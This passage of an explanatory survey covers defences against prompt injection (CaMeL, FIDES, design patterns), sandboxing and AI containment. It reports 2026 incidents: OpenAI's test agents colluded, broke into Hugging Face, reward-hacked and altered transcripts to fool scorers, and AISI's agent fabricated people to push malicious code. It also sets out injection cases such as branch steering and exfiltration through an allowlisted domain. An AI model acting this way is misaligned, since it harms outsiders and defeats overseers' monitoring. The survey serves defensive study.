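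Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should treat controlling model outputs as a security problem, using tools such as access controls and user monitoring, and stop expecting machine learning to solve it. They proposed, for example, restricting replies to forms that a program can check exactly.

The developer writes a list of approved templates with gaps for details. An email assistant might have "[Sender] asks for a meeting on [date] about [subject]" and a few hundred others. The model only chooses a template, and ordinary software fills the gaps. People can read every template before the system is deployed, and a disguised weapons recipe is extremely unlikely to match one. The developer also has to restrict what can go in the gaps, because a "subject" that accepts any text could contain a whole hostile message.

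This would forbid most harmless replies too, as with the bank assistant that could reply only with leaflet titles. Checking each template separately also doesn't rule out harmful combinations. With 200 templates, there are 320 billion sequences of five replies.

Output templates also don't stop someone from extracting a text one binary digit at a time, since the choice between two approved replies can encode a digit. To prevent that, the developer would have to restrict the user's requests to templates as well. Glukhov and colleagues point out that if the model always gives the same reply to the same request, the developer could then replace it with a lookup table. That would make a poor chatbot, but the restriction is less of a problem inside an agent, where one component often has to pass another only a date, a name or a choice between a few actions.

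## Can system design stop outside text from steering an agent?

An assistant that answers its owner's email has to read whatever strangers send, including prompt injections, because it can't make them write in approved templates. Programmers learned to prevent a similar attack on databases years ago, and many assume the same remedy will work on language models.

### Why the cure for databases doesn't carry over

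Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname. The programmer builds each database command by pasting the customer's text between quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

If someone types `x' OR 'a'='a` in the surname box, the first quotation mark ends the surname early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the command is written in.

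A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, so the command is fixed before the database receives any of the customer's text. The database then compares that text with the surnames on file. The attacker's text can't become a command, and it will probably match nobody.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that reads a CV with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. A database command can use placeholders to keep data separate from instructions, but a model reads both as one stream of tokens. Labelling the CV as data therefore only makes the model less likely to obey the hidden text. David C concludes that there is a good chance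 prompt injection will never be properly fixed the way SQL injection was.

David C recommends thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker will fool the model, and limit what it can do afterwards. One simple rule is that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't use the company's payment system, so a model that has read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to use it either. If the remaining risk is too high, the company may have to do the job without a language model.

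### How CaMeL handles one request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It extends an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through the CaMeL paper's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

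A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A second model with no tools, called the reader, answers the two questions about the notes. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the five lines in order, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

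Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox. Even if that line completely compromises the reader, the reader can only return an answer, which the interpreter stores as the address or the title. The program has no step that forwards a mailbox, so the mailbox isn't forwarded. Outside text can't add a step to the plan, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

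A subtler attacker writes in the notes only that Bob has a new email address. The reader returns the false address, and the original plan would send the document there. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's 2023 design. In CaMeL, the interpreter records that the address came from the notes. The policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts, or only to people who may read the document. The new address fails either test, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

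The attacker could also change the title so that the program fetches the payroll file. A policy based on who may read each file would block the message if Bob has no access to that file. Otherwise, the policy would allow the message and Bob would receive the wrong file.

### What did the tests find?

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", which combines attacks with 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Later tests by other researchers support this for the attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without any attacks. *SecureClaw*'s own system, which lets the model see each result before choosing the next step, completed 59 but didn't stop every attack.

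Strict policies account for part of the loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks with its policies on, about half as many as another design that also enforced information-flow rules.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without any policies, on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from two older models. With GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this resistance may reflect the benchmark's fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed that defences which stop a fixed set of attacks often fail against an attacker who adapts. CaMeL has an advantage against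 such an attacker because rewording an attack doesn't help it add a step to the plan.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen, and stronger models are better at this.

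The few attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration where every agent was running CaMeL correctly, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A coordinating agent got the records from a database agent, then told a third agent to send Julie the summary. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address. The coordinator pasted the summary into its message, so the third agent's planner treated the attacker's words as if they came from its user and added an email to its plan.

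Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass the instruction and the outside text separately, so the receiving planner sees only the instruction. This works much like a parameterised query, and no attack succeeded in their tests.

CaMeL may help much less when an agent works by typing commands into a shell, the text interface to an operating system. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent, the system that writes permissions for each task, to such agents. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks on any of the five models tested. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A plausible explanation is that a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so fixing which tools the agent calls rules out very little.

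### What if the plan has to change?

A fixed plan also fails when something unexpected happens. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programmer's agent that finds a software component missing and has to install it before continuing. Nobody could have listed in advance every file the agent would need while debugging, either. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or its permissions, so the benchmark probably understates this problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) used more open-ended tasks, and GPT-4o completed far fewer of them with any of the defences it compared than with none.

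An agent has to learn from outside text to revise its plan, and an attacker may have written that text. Xiang and colleagues propose letting a model approve changes to the plan, but showing it only a structured description of the proposed change and never the raw web page or email. This makes the model harder to fool, but an attacker could still succeed.

Another approach is to plan for surprises. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click on it. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice covering the page. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

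The extra branches gave attackers a new way to misdirect the agent. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. They call this branch steering because the attacker chooses among the planner's existing steps without adding any.

*Kairos* lets the agent keep working while holding its effects for approval, so the agent doesn't need a fixed plan. On *AgentDyn*'s tasks, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 53.3% to 51.7%. During attacks, however, the agent completed only 37.1% of its users' tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent.

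### Labels instead of a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which also lets the planner choose each step as it goes. Every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels.

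Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. One message, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about them. Alex and Priya may read the first message, and Alex and Marco the second, so only Alex may read text based on both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

FIDES therefore won't send Marco the agent's reply automatically. This protects the figures from an ordinary mistake as well as from a prompt injection.

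If the planner reads untrusted text, its later decisions become untrusted too, and the policy may then block nearly everything useful. FIDES avoids this by replacing the text with a name that the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text itself. When the planner needs information from the text, a second model without tools can read it and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker could still cause a false yes and put a bogus meeting in the calendar, but couldn't send the planner an instruction through a single yes or no.

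Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. The ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings, while FIDES with its checks on completed 50%. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent, without hiding any text, reduced its average to 42%. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES deliberately blocks.

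Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to decide which fields to distrust before anyone attacks. The system's perfect score against those attacks is therefore less impressive than it looks. Its guarantee is also weaker than noninterference, because someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the private data.

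### Simpler designs and rules

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger any harmful action. Their six patterns give up different things:

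| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still change | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, through the results | Any task where one result determines the next step |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside text | The contents of a planned email | Changing course after learning something |
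| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document | Details that don't fit the permitted answer |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles outside text by name, and a model without tools reads it | The values behind the names | Letting the planner read the text itself |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Values the program uses | Steps that nobody can foresee |
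| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The first action, such as a database search | Details of the request that the reply may need |

The last pattern applies when the user is the attacker. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount, the model turns the request into a search for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

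Map-reduce suits a company that wants to collect this month's invoices from a folder of files. One model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who can add files can trick the model into counting a hostile file as an invoice, but could get the same result by adding a fake invoice.

People who connect ready-made tools to an assistant usually can't redesign it like this. Willison (2025) gives them a quicker test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these three prevents the theft. The monitor that blocked the payslip email was based on the same idea.

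Many useful agents need access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send information out. An email assistant, for example, reads a private mailbox that contains messages from strangers, and it sends replies. The ability to send information out is easy to overlook, since even requesting a web page can leak data. Checking whether an agent has all three addresses only data theft, so an agent that reads web pages and can delete its owner's files would pass if it had no way to send anything out.

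Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes that gap. Without human supervision, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An email agent could meet the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, but it would then miss mail from new customers. It could also work in a test mailbox with nothing private in it, though it then couldn't handle the real mailbox. If it instead asked a person to approve replies to strangers, the reviews would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

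Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent spam, false statements in the agent's answers or the agent's own mistakes. The rule is also coarse, because reading a single web page can restrict everything else the agent does in that session. CaMeL and FIDES track individual values, so they can allow more actions, but only if someone supplies the labels and policies.

### Who writes the labels and policies?

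Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker submits a report with instructions for the agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. The agent may be fooled into reading the file. But the file is labelled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public material, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

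This defence depends on developers labelling every source. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted and public. Saltzer and Schroeder advised the opposite, which is to refuse anything that nobody has permitted. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse FIDES's default.

Labels can also be wrong. In a related prototype, Microsoft and GitHub label files from private projects as trusted, so a contractor with access to one could plant an instruction that the agent would treat as reliable. Developers also have to do some setup to connect another company's tools through Microsoft's experimental gateway. They have to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and choose or write a policy.

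Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform takes a less exact approach. It checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and rules written in plain language, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Such rules are much easier to write, but the judge that interprets them can make mistakes.

Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL's main limitations include the work of writing and maintaining policies and the burden on users, who may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

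Xiang and colleagues point out that some exceptions are hard to judge even for a person paying full attention. A coding agent might read instructions on a web page to install a package that seems relevant to its task but is malicious. Programmers often follow such instructions without checking them, so asking a programmer to approve the installation may not help.

### Harm that stays within the rules

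An attacker who can't trigger an action may still corrupt what the agent writes. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction to leave the summary empty. FIDES would send the empty summary because the user asked for a summary and it is going to the right person. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the contents of a message to be trusted, but then the agent could never summarise a stranger's email. A false summary could do more damage than a leak if a manager relied on it to approve a contract.

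These designs also treat the user's request as trusted. If a user asks CaMeL's planner for a program that harasses a former colleague, the interpreter will protect that program from outside interference as it would any other. Only the planner's refusal training, or a policy written to cover such requests, would stop it.

These designs don't ensure that the plan is a good one either. CoSAI (2026), an industry group that works on AI security, describes an agent that was trying to book a gym class in Australia. It found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it cancelled a stranger's. Nobody had injected an instruction, and the agent used access that it legitimately had, so control-flow integrity would not have stopped the cancellation if it had been in the agent's plan. A policy that let the agent cancel only its owner's bookings could have prevented this, but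 someone would have had to foresee the problem that the booking system's makers had missed.

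## How well do sandboxes hold around capable agents?

A sandbox wouldn't have protected the stranger's gym reservation either, because the agent needed access to the booking system to do its job. CoSAI distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from "bounded authority", which limits what the agent may do with it. Companies still rely heavily on sandboxes, because limiting what an agent can reach limits the damage from unforeseen mistakes and attacks.

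Engineers build a sandbox from several parts. A container gives a program its own view of the computer's files and running programs, but usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a program called a hypervisor, so an intruder who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. File limits determine which folders a program can read or change. A network allowlist lets it contact only the outside addresses on the list.

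### What Anthropic learned from containing Claude

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users had approved about 93% of these requests. The company also found that the more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since that share of the requests may have been harmless.

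Anthropic then added a sandbox that let the agent read files and make changes inside the user's project, but blocked the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, so programmers might be more likely to read the ones that remained.

The company later let an automatic check make many of the remaining decisions, the one that misses about 17% of overeager actions. Willison describes an attack on this check by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the check blocked the attempt. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords they can reach.

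A sandbox also helps when the user has been fooled, as in the exercise where Claude sent out a file of cloud passwords in 24 of 25 runs. The request contained nothing suspicious for a filter to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. But a block on outgoing traffic works no matter who gives the instruction.

Anthropic chose to run Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers, in a full virtual machine because it couldn't expect these users to judge whether a command was dangerous. The agent could see only the folder its user had selected, and passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own online service because the product needs it to work.

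An outsider then showed Anthropic how files could leave through that service. If the user's folder contained a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, Claude could follow the instructions and upload the other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network control allowed the upload because its destination was on the list. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

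Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a safe destination, as it had before, because allowing a domain allows every function the domain offers. For example, a company that lets an agent contact a code-sharing website to download software also lets it open accounts there, publish files and write to strangers. Anthropic's fix was to accept only requests that carry the session's own credential. The rule now limits whose account the agent may use as well as which address it may contact, which brings it closer to CoSAI's bounded authority.

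In all of Anthropic's products, the standard hypervisors and other widely used parts held, while parts the company had written itself failed. This is good evidence for using well-tested components, although it covers only the failures somebody noticed. Isolation can also make failures harder to notice. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Their administrators can retrieve a log afterwards but can't watch the agent live.

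### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular vulnerability in a program. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that would block this kind of hacking in its products, to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. The agents could install software from an internal package service shared by many containers. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they left each other messages on the package service and used previously unknown flaws in it to get online.

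Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two researchers from the AI evaluator METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with more safeguards.

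Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained without an exploit.

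Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. But OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read those records, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flag.

OpenAI's report says instead that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks, though this was reward hacking on either account. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work, but the investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully.

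The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

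Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. Running each agent in a separate container should limit the damage to what one agent can do alone, but Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this training led them to also work together through channels they improvised.

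### When did OpenAI notice?

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was probing the internal network, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

Late on July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and restarted the tests on July 7. The agents were online again early the next day. OpenAI says that the managers responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the messages between agents.

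Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a break-in. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted it to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own research computers. On July 20, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. It told the public on July 21.

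OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, and says the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during the test. Both results come from looking back at a known incident, so they are weaker evidence about a new one. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, though so few agents might not have achieved as much.

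Monitoring a boxed model also requires a record that the model can't change, and agents could change at least some of theirs. Some learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, hoping to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts.

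The investigation has limits. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

### What if nothing breaks out?

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out of a confined environment from breaking into someone else's system. OpenAI's agents did both. An agent with an internet connection can attack outsiders without breaking out, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the same month.

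AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, using seven models. The institute had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives the same figures. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

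Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this average hides large differences between models. If the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Some instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

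In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

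AISI's virtual machines held throughout, and no agent tried to break out of them. But nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no monitor was checking their actions as they happened. The activity began on July 25. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI now plans finer network controls and live monitoring, and will require a reason for each grant of internet access.

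Anthropic found similar incidents when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. As Willison recounts, Claude had attacked real organisations in six of them. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. Claude targeted one company because it shared a name with a fictional company in the test. Claude also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before automated scanners had it removed.

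Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, far below AISI's rate. The comparison means little, because Anthropic's total may include many runs without a working internet connection, which couldn't have caused such an incident. The cause also differed from AISI's, since Claude had been given false information about where it was.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek thinks the Hugging Face incident mostly shows that OpenAI's sandbox was poor. In a comment quoted by Willison, he says even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped this way. He says the escape was surprising "because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". California relies on a similar view when it calls the attack foreseeable in its suit.

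OpenAI's own report gives this view considerable support. Many containers shared one password for the package service, and staff let a suspicious run continue. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that OpenAI rebuilt the service without patching an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. The flaws that first let the agents out were unknown and so had no patch, but security engineers' standard defence against unknown flaws is to keep dangerous programs away from shared services. OpenAI has now removed the package service from these containers.

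It is less clear that a well-configured sandbox would hold. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly defeated an ordinary virtual machine. The tester concluded that such a machine gives an agent too many features to attack, including some that look harmless. Anthropic had reported in May that standard hypervisors were dependable. Both findings can be true, because most agents in ordinary products don't try to break the hypervisor, and those that do may be less skilled at it than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

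OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines inside two separate layers of network control. The Trail of Bits result suggests that the outer layer will matter, because an agent may get through the inner one.

Independent researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that AI safety researchers have largely seen these incidents as a crisis for alignment. The two look for a middle position between this view and that of security specialists.

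The OpenAI report also contains evidence for the alignment view. During training, one agent exploited a fault in its environment to copy the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and the training process rewarded it for doing so. The research model increasingly probed forbidden infrastructure over part of its training. A better sandbox might have contained these agents, but they would still have learned to look for a way out.

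Green doubts sandboxing because agents can influence each other through the services they share. In the test runs, the agents had separate containers, but instructions that one agent left on the package service changed what others did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green asks readers to imagine the same thing happening among personal assistants that belong to different people and share email, Slack or documents. A hostile message could then take over one assistant, which would pass it to the next, as a computer worm spreads between machines.

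OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, though Green wrote in September that nobody had yet seen such a worm in the wild. Sandboxing each assistant would limit the damage a worm could do there, but it wouldn't stop the worm from spreading, because an email assistant has to be able to send email. An operator could block messages between its own agents, but not messages from other operators' agents.

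In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Ritika Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. The incidents support this argument, but they also show that people have to act on what they detect. AISI's staff stopped their runs within an hour of an alert, whereas OpenAI's responders saw the warning signs in June and let the test continue.

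### A hypervisor for hostile models

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposed a much stronger sandbox the year before these incidents. In its threat model, the AI model is the attacker and will study its sandbox for weaknesses.

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the programs it confines. The shared caches and other hardware can leak information about what the hypervisor is doing. Guillotine would give the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory, with no wiring that would let the model's cores read the hypervisor's memory.

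To use a network, a disk or a graphics chip, the model would have to write a request in a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor would check whether the request was reasonable and, if so, operate the device itself. It could also pause the model, inspect its memory and prevent it from creating new program code. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be simple enough for engineers to prove it correct. For access to hardware, this design comes close to meeting Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor.

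Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the model can use its approved connections.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
3. **Severed:** the model loses all its connections but stays switched on for study.
4. **Offline:** the power goes off, and switches disconnect the cables in a way that staff can reverse.
5. **Decapitation:** the system damages the cables, so staff have to replace them.
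6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the computers.

The hypervisor can tighten the isolation but can't relax it. Any three of the system's seven administrators can vote to tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. A model that had manipulated four administrators still couldn't get more freedom, and the other three could cut it off. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline automatically. With rules like these, the June 27 alarm could have restricted OpenAI's agents without anyone having to decide to stop a test.

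The design would be expensive, and the paper proposes it without measuring how much it would slow a model down. The design also leaves the hardest decision, whether the model is misbehaving, to a separate detector that Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box. They suggest several existing methods for the detector, including filters and monitoring of the model's internal activity, but such filters can miss a disguised request. If the detector missed an attack, the hypervisor would carry out the model's requests as usual.

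Guillotine systems would refuse direct connections from one another to keep models from working together. That refusal would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which communicated through a package service they all had permission to use. To prevent that, the hypervisor would have needed a rule to distinguish normal requests to the service from those carrying messages.

Mickens and colleagues want governments to require such hypervisors for the most dangerous models, with inspections modelled partly on those for nuclear weapons treaties. Companies that complied could face less legal liability if something still went wrong. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, an interview published after the 2026 incidents, Mickens says a key challenge is making sure companies use the safety mechanisms that exist. He praises OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing their reports, but notes that outsiders can't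 fully verify them or tell whether similar escapes had already happened unannounced.

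## How much can leave through the answers a box allows?

Mickens and colleagues' hypervisor would control every device a model could use, but people would still read the model's answers. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this problem. A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data, perhaps to work out a tax bill, and worries that it will pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson assumed that the operating system already blocked unauthorised access to other files, then listed ways the data could still get out and sorted them into three kinds of channel.

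Storage channels use anything that one program can change and another can read. The tax program might write the customer's income to a file in its owner's folder. If it can't write files, it can use a lock. Many systems stop one program from opening a file while another is writing to it, so the tax program can hold a file open to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. The owner's program keeps trying to open the file and learns each digit from whether it succeeds. OpenAI's agents used a storage channel when they left each other messages on the package service.

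Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for using the program. If the price varies between $10.00 and $10.99, the cents can reveal two digits of the customer's income. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. The tax program could alternate between heavy calculation and reading from the disk, while another program on the same machine measures its own slowdown. Other users' activity makes the signal noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code can get the message through however small the effect is. Even at one bit (a yes-or-no choice) per second, a covert channel would leak 86,400 bits a day.

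The operating system can close the lock channel by giving the tax program its own copy of the file. For the bill and the covert channels, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything the program puts into them. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system slows the program or adds pointless disk reads until its activity matches a pattern the customer chose. This can be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate a small leak might only limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones slowed the system unreasonably.

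A language model's legitimate channel is its answers, and it is the hardest channel to close. Restricting a tax program's bill doesn't make the tax calculation any worse, because the bill is a by-product. But people run a language model for its answers, so restricting them can make the model less useful. Users also can't mask an answer by determining it in advance, because then they wouldn't need to ask. Lampson was also trying to keep data from reaching anyone except the customer, whereas a chatbot's answer may harm the customer who asked for it.

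### Counting the possible answers

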